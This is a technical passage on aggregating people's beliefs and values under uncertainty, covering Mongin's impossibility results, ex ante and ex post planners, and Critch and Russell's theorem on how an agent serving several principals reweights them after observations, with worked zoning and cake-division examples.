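If the bracket with the beliefs were 0 for every pair of states, the two beliefs would be proportional, and since both add up to 1, they would be the same. If the bracket with the utilities were 0 for every pair of outcomes, one utility function would be a rescaling of the other. We have assumed that neither is the case, so some choice of states and outcomes makes both brackets non-zero. For that choice, the difference can be 0 only if a₁ or a₂ is 0.

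The coefficients a₁ and a₂ can't both be 0, because the planner would then be indifferent to everything. Suppose a₂ = 0, which leaves p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x). Summing over all the states gives u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x), and substituting this back gives p₀(s) = p₁(s). So the planner has the first person's beliefs, and the planner's utilities are the first person's multiplied by a₁, which reverses them if a₁ is negative.

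We can check this on the zoning numbers, with more building as the reference outcome, so that the lawsuit is worth −1 to both raters. The right-hand side is

| | Less building | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9a₁ − 0.6a₂ | −0.9a₁ − 0.3a₂ |
| Not E | 0.1a₁ − 1.4a₂ | −0.1a₁ − 0.7a₂ |

and the difference of products is −1.8a₁a₂, so one weight must be 0. With equal weights of 1, the column for less building contains 0.3 if E is true and −1.3 if it isn't. Each entry should be a probability multiplied by the planner's single utility for less building, but probabilities aren't negative and the two entries have opposite signs. A planner who adds up the raters' expected utilities in effect wants less building in the state that rater 1 expects and more building in the state that rater 2 expects.

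### What each Pareto condition leaves

The proof used Pareto indifference. Mongin worked out the consequences of the other conditions, again for two people who differ in both beliefs and values:

| Condition | Planners who satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Those who copy one person's belief, and either copy or reverse that person's utilities |
| Weak Pareto | Those who copy one person's belief and utilities |
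| Strong Pareto | None |

Weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference whenever the two utility functions aren't rescalings of each other, although it looks less demanding because it doesn't apply when people are indifferent. For such utility functions, both people prefer some lottery to another. Suppose both are indifferent between acts f and g. If we add a tiny chance of the better lottery to f and the same chance of the worse one to g, both people strictly prefer the modified f, so the planner must too. Shrinking the chance towards zero shows that the planner can't rank f below g. The same argument with f and g exchanged shows that the planner is indifferent. Weak Pareto also excludes a planner who reverses someone's preferences.

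Strong Pareto rules out even dictators, because a dictator is indifferent to some things that matter to others. Rater 1 is indifferent between more building for certain and a fair coin toss between less building and a lawsuit, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. For rater 2 the coin toss is worth −1.5. Strong Pareto therefore requires the planner to prefer more building for certain, but a planner who copies rater 1 is indifferent. A planner who follows rater 1 and lets rater 2 break ties would satisfy strong Pareto, but would violate the axiom that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, because the smallest gain to rater 1 would outweigh any loss to rater 2.

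### Disagreement about facts alone or about values alone

The impossibility arises only when the two people disagree about both beliefs and utilities. If they share a belief, it factors out, as it did when Ines and Paul agreed about the road. If they share a utility function u instead, the right-hand side of the main equation becomes [a₁p₁(s) + a₂p₂(s)]u(x), and the planner can use u with a weighted average of their beliefs.

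| | Same values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Same beliefs** | The planner shares their belief and values | The planner uses the shared belief and a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem |
| **Different beliefs** | The planner uses the shared values and a weighted average of beliefs | The planner must copy one person, and no planner satisfies strong Pareto |

For example, if rater 2 had rater 1's values, a planner with a probability of 0.6 for E would never go against a preference the two shared. This is consistent with Nehring's example, in which a planner with averaged beliefs would overturn two investors' shared refusal, because that planner averages the probability of each event separately. A planner who averages the probabilities of complete states keeps the investors' 0.09 for "both events occur" and also refuses. However, this planner treats the two events as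 linked, although both investors consider them independent.

The smallest differences in belief and value are enough to move from the harmless cells of the table to the impossible one, but the harm done by a compromise grows gradually. For two people with equal weights, the average of their gains differs from the gain calculated with average beliefs and average values by a quarter of the product of their difference in beliefs and their difference in values. In the comparison between a and b, the raters' belief factors, 2P(E) − 1, differ by 1.2 and their values by 3. A quarter of 1.2 × 3 is 0.9, which is the distance between the raters' average gain of 0.8 and the planner's −0.1. If the raters' values had differed by 0.3 instead of 3, the distance would have been 0.09.

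Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, gives a general way to measure such lapses. Suppose that whenever everyone considers x at least as good as y, the planner's utility for x is at most ε below that for y. Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when the planner's utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. The planner who averages the zoning raters' beliefs and values always has a utility within 0.45 of the average of their expected utilities, so this planner may override their unanimous preferences, but never by more than 0.9. Strict dictatorship follows only if the planner may never override a unanimous preference, even slightly.

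The impossibility can persist when people have vaguer beliefs, though some economists have hoped that such people would be easier to satisfy. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, people and planner consider every possible probability distribution and regard some as more plausible than others. They prefer one act to another only if it does better under the distributions they find most plausible. Under less plausible distributions they tolerate a shortfall, which can be larger when the distribution is less plausible. They may be unable to compare some acts. If people's values are sufficiently diverse, the planner can give everyone a positive weight only if some distribution is among the most plausible for all of them. If one rater's most plausible probability for E is 0.60 and the other's is 0.61, the planner must ignore one of them, even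 if each finds the other's figure nearly as plausible as their own.

### Larger groups

According to Brandl's summary of Mongin's theorem, the planner must copy one person unless everyone has the same belief or the same utility function. This is correct for two people, but for three or more it also requires an assumption about how varied the group is, and that assumption often fails.

With n people, Pareto indifference gives p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x). If we apply it to an outcome that occurs in every state, the probabilities add up to 1 and we get u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x). Substituting this for u₀ and collecting terms gives

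a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0.

Suppose the utility functions are *affinely independent*, meaning that nobody's is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. The terms then can't cancel, so every coefficient must be 0, and everyone with a nonzero weight has exactly the planner's belief. There is therefore a belief dictator, or several who share the same belief.

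Mongin also proved a counterpart for beliefs. If nobody's belief is a weighted combination of the others', everyone with a non-zero weight has the planner's utilities, up to scale and possibly sign. The two kinds of independence lead to different conclusions:

| Independence assumed | Under weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | There is a belief dictator | No planner exists unless all beliefs are identical |
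| Beliefs | There is a utility dictator | No planner exists unless all utilities are rescalings of one another, possibly with the sign reversed |
| Both | One person is both | No planner exists |

Utilities are affinely independent if and only if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Suppose only Ana cares about trees, only Bo about parking and only Cem about noise. All three then prefer a lottery with an equal chance of improving each of these to one with an equal chance of making each worse. So people whose values are this diverse always rank some pair of lotteries the same way.

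Such independence is impossible if there are many people and few outcomes. If we set the utility of a reference outcome to 0, a utility function over m outcomes is a list of m − 1 numbers, so at most m − 1 utility functions can be independent. Likewise, at most k beliefs over k states can be independent. If 500 raters judge a question with ten relevant outcomes, at most nine of them can have independent utilities, so the theorem for affinely independent utilities doesn't apply to the group. Mongin showed that in such cases there may be a planner who copies nobody.

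The original zoning example, without the lawsuit, is the smallest case. It has only two outcomes, and rater 2's value of −2 for less building over more is rater 1's value of 1 rescaled with the sign reversed. Suppose the planner gives rater 1 a weight of 1 and rater 2 a weight of 2. The planner's value for less building over more is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and the probability of E is (1 × 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 × (−2)) / (−3) = 0.1. This planner's gain from a over b is (2 × 0.1 − 1) × (−3) = 2.4, which is 0.8 from rater 1 plus twice 0.8 from rater 2. The planner always respects the raters' shared preferences, but only by holding a belief that neither rater would accept, since both think E at least three times as likely. The planner's forecast also depends on the raters' values, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's separation condition excludes. If rater 2's value changed from −2 to −4, the planner's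 probability for E would rise from 0.1 to about 0.21, although nobody had learnt anything about the rule.

Larger groups allow a more attractive solution. For example, suppose the lawsuit remains a possible outcome and two more raters join, giving one rater for each combination of the two beliefs and the two sets of values.

| | Probability of E | Value of less building over more | Gain from a over b |
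|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Rater 3 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Rater 4 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Planner using the averages | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

These gains are the four cells of Levi's test, but each now belongs to an actual person. Their average again matches the planner's −0.1, and the two match for every other act too, because the sum of the four products of beliefs and utilities factors into (p₁ + p₂)(u₁ + u₂). A planner who averages beliefs and values therefore satisfies even strong Pareto in this group. The planner still prefers b, but so do raters 3 and 4, so the planner isn't overriding a unanimous preference.

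The solution works because a rater's belief gives no clue to the rater's values. If ten raters were like rater 1, ten like rater 2, and only one each like raters 3 and 4, a planner who counted everyone equally would fail, because the total weight on type 1 times the total weight on type 2 must equal the total on type 3 times the total on type 4. The planner could meet this condition by counting each of the two unusual raters ten times, but most people would consider that unfair.

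Adding moderate raters doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a third rater is halfway between raters 1 and 2 in everything, with a probability of 0.6 for E and values of −0.5 for less building and −1 for the lawsuit. With equal weights on all three raters, the difference of products in the table is −2.7, so no planner fits. The same is true however many raters we place along the line between raters 1 and 2, if the planner gives positive weight to at least two who differ. The size of a group matters less than whether its factual disagreements correlate with its disagreements about values. They plausibly do on many political questions, where people who dislike a policy's aims also tend to doubt that it will work.

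### Values that depend on the state

The proofs above also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which is often false. For example, the value of an insurance payout to the buyer depends on whether the buyer is alive to spend it. Mongin investigated whether dropping the assumption would remove the conflict.

The impossibility disappears if values can vary with the state without restriction. The sum of the zoning raters' expected utilities then describes an acceptable planner, who likes less building if E is true and dislikes it otherwise. But the planner no longer has a definite belief about E. The entry of 0.3 for less building under E fits a planner who gives E a probability of 0.6 and values less building there at 0.5, and equally one who gives E a probability of 0.1 and values it at 3. Both planners make the same choices. Mongin thought this was too much to give up,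 because without determinate probabilities little remains of the Bayesian theory that the planner was supposed to satisfy.

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested a way of recovering the probabilities. In their method, people rank acts by their actual beliefs and also as they would if they held some specified belief. The hypothetical rankings show what each outcome is worth to them in each state, and their actual rankings then show what they believe. Mongin doubted that everyone could make sense of the hypothetical question.

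With values identified in this way, much of the conflict returns. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that two people can reach a Pareto compromise that obeys expected utility theory only under very restrictive conditions. In Mongin's version for two people, for each state, either the planner's probability equals one of theirs, or all three have the same utilities in that state, up to rescaling.

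With three or more people, the conflict can be confined to some of the states. Mongin describes two holidaymakers. In good weather, one prefers climbing to canoeing and doesn't mind whether they picnic or swim, while the other cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither has a preference among the four activities. In a group with these tastes, the planner must adopt someone's relative probabilities for the various kinds of good weather, but the argument doesn't extend to bad weather.

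Mongin also constructed a case with three people and three states in which the planner doesn't copy any one person. Each person rules out a different state and gives the other two equal probability. The planner gives every state a probability of one third and satisfies strong Pareto. The example works because in each state one person's utilities are a combination of the other two's. Mongin concluded that state-dependent values don't reliably avoid the conflict, and that a planner who faces it must give up either the Pareto principle for acts or the expected utility theory that the individuals follow.

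## Keeping unanimity and giving up a single collective belief

Someone who thinks a planner should not overrule a unanimous town will want to keep the Pareto principle and weaken the rationality requirements on the planner.

The simplest way to keep unanimity without a single collective belief is *ex ante aggregation*. Each person calculates the expected utility of every act using their own belief, and the planner adds up the results with positive weights. If everyone prefers f to g, every term in the sum is larger for f, so the planner prefers f. If one person prefers f and the rest are indifferent, the planner still prefers f. Ex ante aggregation therefore satisfies even strong Pareto, which no expected-utility planner can satisfy for two people who differ in both beliefs and values.

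In welfare economics, *ex ante* means before anyone knows which state is true, and *ex post* means afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe an ex post planner as one who applies a theory of rational choice directly to uncertain acts and follows people's unanimous preferences only about what happens in each state. In the version that Gilboa and colleagues support, the planner takes a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs, as the zoning planner did.

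Ex ante aggregation needs less information, because the planner must know how much each person expects to gain, on a common scale, but not what anyone believes. Mongin counts this as a definite advantage for planners like the insurer with the panel of experts. A developer who tries to infer a group of raters' average utility from their comparisons, without asking what they believe, is also aggregating ex ante, perhaps without deliberately choosing to.

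### The covariance between beliefs and values

We can calculate exactly how far the two methods differ. Let the weights a₁, …, aₙ add up to one. Write p̄(s) for the weighted average of the probabilities that people give to state s, and ū(x) for the weighted average of their utilities for outcome x. For any two numbers xᵢ and yᵢ that belong to each person i, the covariance is the weighted average of (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). Multiplying out the brackets shows that

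average of xᵢyᵢ = x̄ȳ + covariance of xᵢ and yᵢ.

If act f yields the outcome f(s) in state s, person i's expected utility is the sum over states of pᵢ(s)uᵢ(f(s)). We apply the rule to each state, with pᵢ(s) as xᵢ and uᵢ(f(s)) as yᵢ, and add up the results:

a₁EU₁(f) + … + aₙEUₙ(f) = [sum over s of p̄(s)ū(f(s))] + [sum over s of the covariance of pᵢ(s) and uᵢ(f(s))].

The left-hand side is the ex ante value of f. The first bracket on the right is its ex post value, calculated with the average belief and the average utility. The second bracket is positive if the people who think a state likely also tend to like what f does in that state.

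In the zoning example with equal weights, if more building has utility 0 for both raters, less building has utility 1 for rater 1 and −2 for rater 2.

| | Ex post value | Covariance | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a (less building if E) | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Response b (less building if not E) | 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 | −0.3 × 1.5 = −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

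So the gain of 0.8 that both raters expect from a is the sum of −0.1 from their average views and 0.9 from the match between what each expects and what each wants. The same calculation works for the earlier cases of agreement, the duel, where each man is 85% sure of winning, and the bet on the share price, where utility is the money won or lost.

| Comparison | Ex post gain | Covariance | Ex ante gain |
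|---|---|---|---|
| Duel over no duel | −2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| $100 bet over no bet | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Alice and Bob: y over x | −1.55 | 3.25 | 1.7 |

The bet's expected gain is entirely covariance, as we should expect from an act that only moves money between people who disagree.

The covariance can also raise the ex ante value of a policy that divides people. Suppose that supporters think a policy has an 80% chance of working and value its success at 1, while an equal number of opponents think it has a 20% chance and value its success at −1. The ex post value is 0, since the average probability is 50% and the average value of success is 0. The ex ante value is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, because the opponents expect the policy to fail and so have little reason to resist it.

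The two methods rank all acts alike if beliefs and values are uncorrelated across people, meaning that their covariance is zero for every state and every difference between two outcomes. With two equally weighted people, this happens only if they share beliefs or share values. In a larger group it can also happen when people differ in both, as with the four zoning raters who held every combination of the two beliefs and the two sets of values. The proof for larger groups required the weighted sum of [p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)]uᵢ(x) to be zero, and if p₀ is the average belief, that sum is the covariance with its sign reversed.

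How much of a gain counts as covariance depends on how we describe the problem. When we described the zoning question in terms of rents, the raters wanted the same thing and disagreed only about facts. The ex ante gain from a was still 0.8, but the covariance was zero and the ex post gain, calculated from the average probabilities of complete states, was also 0.8. Hild's objection that redescribing a decision can reverse it therefore doesn't apply to ex ante aggregation. However, the ex ante gain can be 0.8 whether the raters share an interest or have incompatible hopes.

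### A planner without probabilities

An ex ante planner who gives the two duelists equal weight rates either man's death 2 lower than no duel. Yet the planner rates the duel 0.1 higher than no duel, even though it is certain to kill one of them. The planner thus gives up one of the least controversial principles of rational choice, *statewise dominance*, the principle that an act is worse than another if its outcome is worse in every state.

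We also can't attribute a probability for E to such a planner. We usually find someone's probability for E by looking for a gamble with known odds that they consider equivalent to a bet on E. Using the zoning raters' average expected utilities, the planner values "a lawsuit if E, more building if not" at −0.6. A certain lawsuit is worth −1 and more building is worth 0, so the bet is equivalent to a 60% chance of a lawsuit, which suggests a probability of 0.6. If we replace the lawsuit with less building, the bet on E becomes response a, which is worth 0.15, while less building for certain is worth −0.5. An equivalent gamble would need to offer less building with probability −0.3, so there is none.

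Instead, the planner wants less building in one state and more in the other. If E is true, rater 1's wishes count three times as much as rater 2's, because rater 1 gave E three times the probability that rater 2 did.

Mongin keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for acts but lets values vary freely with the state. He proves that, under Pareto indifference, the planner's function in each state must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions in that state, plus a constant. The paradox therefore disappears for any group, but only because such a planner has no definite belief.

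Much of the conflict returned once the hypothetical rankings of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind pinned down the probabilities, and Mongin's proof shows where. Suppose that everyone uses the same hypothetical belief and that the planner respects unanimity in both the hypothetical and the actual rankings. Let vᵢ(s, x) be the value of outcome x to person i in state s. The hypothetical rankings make the planner's value a weighted sum of these, with weights bᵢ. The actual rankings make the planner's probability times that value a weighted sum of the terms pᵢ(s)vᵢ(s, x), with weights aᵢ. Combining the two gives

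[b₁p₀(s) − a₁p₁(s)]v₁(s, x) + … + [bₙp₀(s) − aₙpₙ(s)]vₙ(s, x) = 0.

If people's values in state s are independent of one another, every bracket must be zero. Across all the states where this holds, the planner's relative probabilities must match those of anyone with positive weights. Where people's values aren't independent, as for the two holidaymakers in bad weather, the equation doesn't require the planner's probabilities to match anyone's.

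A parallel result concerns values. If nobody's values change within an event, such as weather that is either excellent or fair, and people's probabilities for the states within that event are independent, the planner must copy one person's values there. Mongin points out that narrowing the event makes constant values more plausible but independent beliefs less plausible. A planner could end up copying one person's probabilities about some events and another person's values in others, and be largely unconstrained elsewhere.

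Mongin and Pivato limit what is lost by separating two sources of uncertainty. People may disagree about the probabilities for one source, such as the effect of the zoning rule, but agree about those for the other, such as a fair spinner. In one of their two compromises, the planner satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle in full and shares everyone's probabilities for the spinner. The planner has no probabilities for the disputed source and only records people's preferences about it. So the planner is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser on every question where people agree about the probabilities.

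Mongin and Pivato consider it an advantage that this planner's values can vary with the disputed state, but accept that the method still honours spurious unanimity. I doubt this is an advantage in the zoning case. The value of an insurance payout does depend on the state, but less building doesn't become better for the town because the rule turns out to cut building. The planner values it more in that state only because the rater who likes it was confident that the state would occur.

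### Planners with a range of probabilities

Another way to relax the planner's rationality is to drop the requirement that the planner can compare every pair of acts. Truman Bewley proposed a model in which a person considers a set of probability distributions plausible, and prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them. Otherwise the person has no firm preference. Danan and colleagues call a preference that passes this test *unambiguous*, and require the planner to have every unambiguous preference that all individuals share.

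In their example, France thinks that warming will reach 4°C under a European climate policy with a probability between 10% and 50%, and Britain thinks the probability is between 40% and 60%. If people's values are diverse enough, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the planner's set of probabilities must lie within the overlap of the sets of everyone who gets a positive weight. If both governments get a positive weight, the planner may use only probabilities between 40% and 50%.

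To see why, suppose the planner also considered 20% plausible. Imagine a contract that affects only Britain and is worth signing if the probability of 4°C exceeds 30%. Britain prefers to sign under every probability it considers plausible, and France is indifferent. Unanimity therefore requires the planner to favour signing, but at 20% the contract isn't worth signing.

Overlap also rules out the troubling kind of agreement. If two people both consider some probability plausible and both unambiguously prefer an act, they both prefer it at that shared probability. The zoning raters can't both strictly prefer a once their ranges overlap, because at any common probability for E their gains from a over b have opposite signs or are both zero. The Pareto principle is then easier to satisfy because fewer unanimous preferences remain.

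The planner's range can't be wider than the range of anyone with positive weight, so the planner may be more definite than the people it serves. France would be undecided about a contract that is worth signing only if the probability is above 35%, but a planner who uses 40% to 50% would sign it. If someone with positive weight has a single precise belief, the planner must adopt it. If a third government were certain that the probability was exactly 45%, the planner would have to use 45%. If that government insisted on 55%, the planner would have to give zero weight to either it or France. It seems perverse that the least flexible member has the most influence on the group's forecast.

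Danan and colleagues prove that if every individual has a precise belief, allowing the planner a range of beliefs gains nothing, because the planner must still have a single belief. With zoning raters at 0.9 and 0.3, one rater must therefore still be a dictator.

When the ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues use a weaker principle, which applies only to acts whose possible outcomes everyone values the same way. This lets the planner use any weighted average of probabilities that individuals consider plausible. If France's range were 10% to 30%, the planner could use anything from 10% to 60%, including 35%, which neither government considers plausible. A suitable planner therefore always exists, but it no longer respects every shared preference.

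The widest range this allows corresponds to a "belief-neutral" criterion that Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed in 2014. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains, they were concerned that psychological biases distort people's beliefs. Their planner prefers a policy only if it is better under every weighted average of those beliefs, and so can't rank every pair. The criterion settles the duel, which is worth −2 whoever wins, and it rejects the $100 bet if both investors dislike risk. It doesn't settle the zoning question because, with an average value of −0.5 for less building, a is better than b by 0.2 if E has probability 0.3 and worse by 0.4 if E has probability 0.9.

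A planner who must decide anyway can complete the ranking. Danan and colleagues show that practically any consistent way of doing this scores each act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility, where more weight on the lowest means more caution. For the zoning planner, the expected utility of a runs from −0.45 to −0.15 and that of b from −0.35 to −0.05, so any fixed degree of caution favours b by 0.1. But the degree of caution may differ between acts, and there is no reason within the theory to choose one rule over another.

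Zuber (2015) found that a planner cannot respect unanimity when people have complete preferences from a wide class that allows for caution about uncertain odds, except where all the individuals and the planner maximise subjective expected utility with the same beliefs. Danan and colleagues avoid this result by asking the planner to respect only the part of each person's preferences that doesn't depend on their attitude to uncertainty.

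### Degrees of plausibility

A range treats a probability as either plausible or not. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* makes plausibility a matter of degree, yet the planner must still ignore one of two raters whose most plausible probabilities for E are 0.60 and 0.61. The reason lies in how the model handles shortfalls. Person i considers f at least as good as g if, for every distribution p,

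(expected utility of f under p) + cᵢ(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

Here cᵢ(p) is the shortfall that person i tolerates under p, and it equals 0 for the most plausible distributions. If people's values are diverse and the planner satisfies the Pareto principle, the shortfall the planner tolerates under each p must be at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i, where αᵢ is that person's weight.

Suppose the first rater tolerates a shortfall equal to the distance between P(E) and 0.60, and the second tolerates one equal to the distance between P(E) and 0.61. If both raters have positive weights, the planner must tolerate some shortfall at every probability. Such a planner would consider an act at least as good as one that is slightly better in every state. The model therefore requires the planner's tolerance to be 0 at some probability, so one rater must get zero weight.

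The planner also loses transitivity under gradual tolerance. Suppose the planner tolerates a shortfall of up to 1 under some distribution, where f falls short of g by 0.8 and g falls short of h by 0.8. The planner can accept f as at least as good as g, and g as at least as good as h, but not f as at least as good as h, because f falls short of h by 1.6. If we require transitivity, the planner goes back to having a range of distributions, which must lie within the overlap of the sets of distributions that each person with weight finds most plausible.

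Two weaker principles imply the same requirement on the planner, and I think this is the more important finding. The first is that the planner respects unanimity about outcomes that are certain. The second, called Liberalism, is that the planner follows a person's preference when a choice affects only that person, such as the colour of their shirt. Neither requires the planner to honour the kind of agreement Mongin criticised.

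For example, suppose Ana and Bo are each planning a garden party, and each would move indoors if the chance of rain exceeded 40%. Ana thinks the chance is 20% and stays outside, while Bo thinks it is 60% and moves in. Each party affects only its host. A planner with a single belief about the rain can't agree with both of them, even though their interests don't conflict. An ex ante planner can agree with both by using each host's belief to judge that host's party. So a planner who wants to keep a single collective belief must not only reject spurious agreements but also be willing to disagree with people about choices that affect only them.

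It is still an open question whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would give a workable rule for gradual beliefs. The common-taste restriction doesn't carry over neatly, because the result depends on which pair of outcomes we use to measure tolerance.

### Respecting people who withhold judgement

People who hold a range of probabilities often can't rank two acts, and the ordinary Pareto principle doesn't constrain the planner when they can't. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* adds the requirement that if nobody considers x at least as good as y, the planner must not either.

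This leads to dictatorship in values even if everyone has the same range. Suppose two politicians are considering a reform. In state A it gives the first a utility of 30 and the second −70, and in state B the numbers are reversed. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both consider any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. At 0.8 the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and at 0.2 the second expects the same. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so the planner must not say so either. But the reform has an average utility of −20 in both states, so a planner with equal weights must prefer the status quo under every belief.

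In general, if people's values are diverse, the planner can give positive weight to several people only if they all have the same single belief. Otherwise the planner must copy one person's values. I think this casts more doubt on the unanimity principle than on ranges of probabilities. Each politician doubts the status quo only because of a probability at which the other would reject the reform. Their shared hesitation is spurious in the same way as the raters' shared preference, and is a weaker basis for a collective judgement.

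Respecting people's hesitation causes no such trouble when the probabilities are given. Kurata and Nakamura study people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so each person has several utility functions. If nobody considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B, each person has some utility function that favours B. A weighted sum of those functions also favours B, so the planner can respect everyone's hesitation by using a set of utility functions that includes such a sum for every combination of individual ones. When probabilities differ, the politicians' reasons don't combine in this way.

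Restricting the silence principle to acts whose outcomes everyone values alike also restores a workable rule, and it corrects a weakness in the common-taste rule of Danan and colleagues. Suppose both politicians get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so the reform is worth adopting only if the probability of A is at least 0.7. The first politician's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8 and the second's is 0.2 to 0.3, so neither endorses the reform. Danan and colleagues' condition would still let the planner use 0.8 alone and adopt it. The silence principle prevents this because, for every combination of one plausible belief from each person, the planner's set must contain some weighted average of them. For 0.6 and 0.3, that average is at most 0.6, which is below the 0.7 needed to adopt the reform.

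If the politicians' ranges stay apart like this, a planner with the single belief 0.45 can satisfy the condition, since 0.45 lies between any figure the first accepts and any figure the second accepts. But if both hold the range 0.2 to 0.8, no single belief satisfies it, because the planner's range must include 0.2 to cover the case where both use 0.2, and 0.8 to cover the case where both use 0.8. If the planner also satisfies the common-taste principle, the planner's range must be exactly theirs, and the planner must be undecided whenever they are.

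## Decisions made after new observations

The planners discussed so far choose once. An AI agent that works for several people, its *principals*, over months keeps learning about the world, and what it learns will fit some principals' beliefs better than others'. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and then Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that such an agent must give more weight over time to the wishes of whichever principal predicted its observations better. Otherwise, the principals miss an arrangement that they would all have preferred at the start.

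### A bet on the colour of a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

A *policy* is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does after anything it might observe. These are some of the robot's possible policies:

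| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Whole cake to Alice if red, split if green | 29 | 18 | 30 if red, 40 if green |
| Always give Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The second policy is in effect a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, so both prefer it to splitting the cake. It is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that if each judges by their own belief, no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

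Suppose we instead build the robot to add up their utilities after it has seen the cake, with a fixed weight r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Whatever the colour, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives the cake to Bob if r is below one third, splits it if r is between one third and two thirds, and gives it to Alice if r is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds there is a tie, which the robot could break by looking at the colour. But each tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to one particular person, so the other person still expects at most 20, and no fixed weight reproduces the bet.

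The robot's choice depends on when it applies the weights. If it gives Alice and Bob equal weight and compares whole policies before seeing the cake, it chooses the bet, which is worth 27 to each of them. If it then sees a red cake and adds up their utilities with the same weights, it prefers to split the cake. So a robot that uses ex ante aggregation and reconsiders after each observation will break the agreement it started with.

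### How the weights must change

To keep the agreement, the robot has to change the weights as it learns. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Let p₁(h) be the probability that the first principal originally gave to those observations, supposing that the agent acted as it did, and let EU₁(a | h) be the first principal's expected utility from action a, calculated with that principal's own belief after updating on h. Define p₂ and EU₂ in the same way. The theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to one, such that after every history the agent chooses the action that maximises

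w₁ · p₁(h) · EU₁(a | h) + w₂ · p₂(h) · EU₂(a | h).

The agent therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to judge that principal's interests, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what has been observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. The robot would carry out the same bet if Alice's starting weight were anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11.

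Disagreement doesn't always lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the weights after a red cake would be 0.3 and 0.2, so splitting the cake would score 10 and giving it all to Alice would score 9. Because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, with equal weights each of them must be more than two thirds sure to prefer a bet to an even split.

The "if and only if" depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. If Alice has all the weight and is certain that the cake will be red, the formula allows the robot to throw away a green cake, which would hurt Bob without changing Alice's expected utility. Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless another is better for both principals, so the theorem holds exactly. Under the stricter definition above, the "if and only if" can fail when a weight is zero.

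The proof uses the fact that the agent can choose between policies at random before it does anything else. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. Random choices fill in the straight lines between the points, so the policies form a convex polygon. A policy lies on the upper right boundary of the polygon exactly when it maximises w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂ for some weights. In the cake example, the corners of that boundary are (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30). With equal weights, the bet, at (27, 27), has the highest weighted sum.

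Suppose someone tosses a hidden coin before the agent starts. With probability w₁ the world works as the first principal believes, and the agent earns the first principal's utility. With probability w₂ the world works as the second principal believes, and the agent earns the second principal's utility. A policy's expected payoff in this single decision problem is w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂, so the Pareto-optimal policies are those that are best for some weighting of the coin. After each history, a single decision maker should choose the action with the highest expected payoff given that history. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on the first principal is then proportional to w₁p₁(h), which gives the formula. With equal starting weights, a robot that sees a red cake is 90% sure that the coin landed on Alice.

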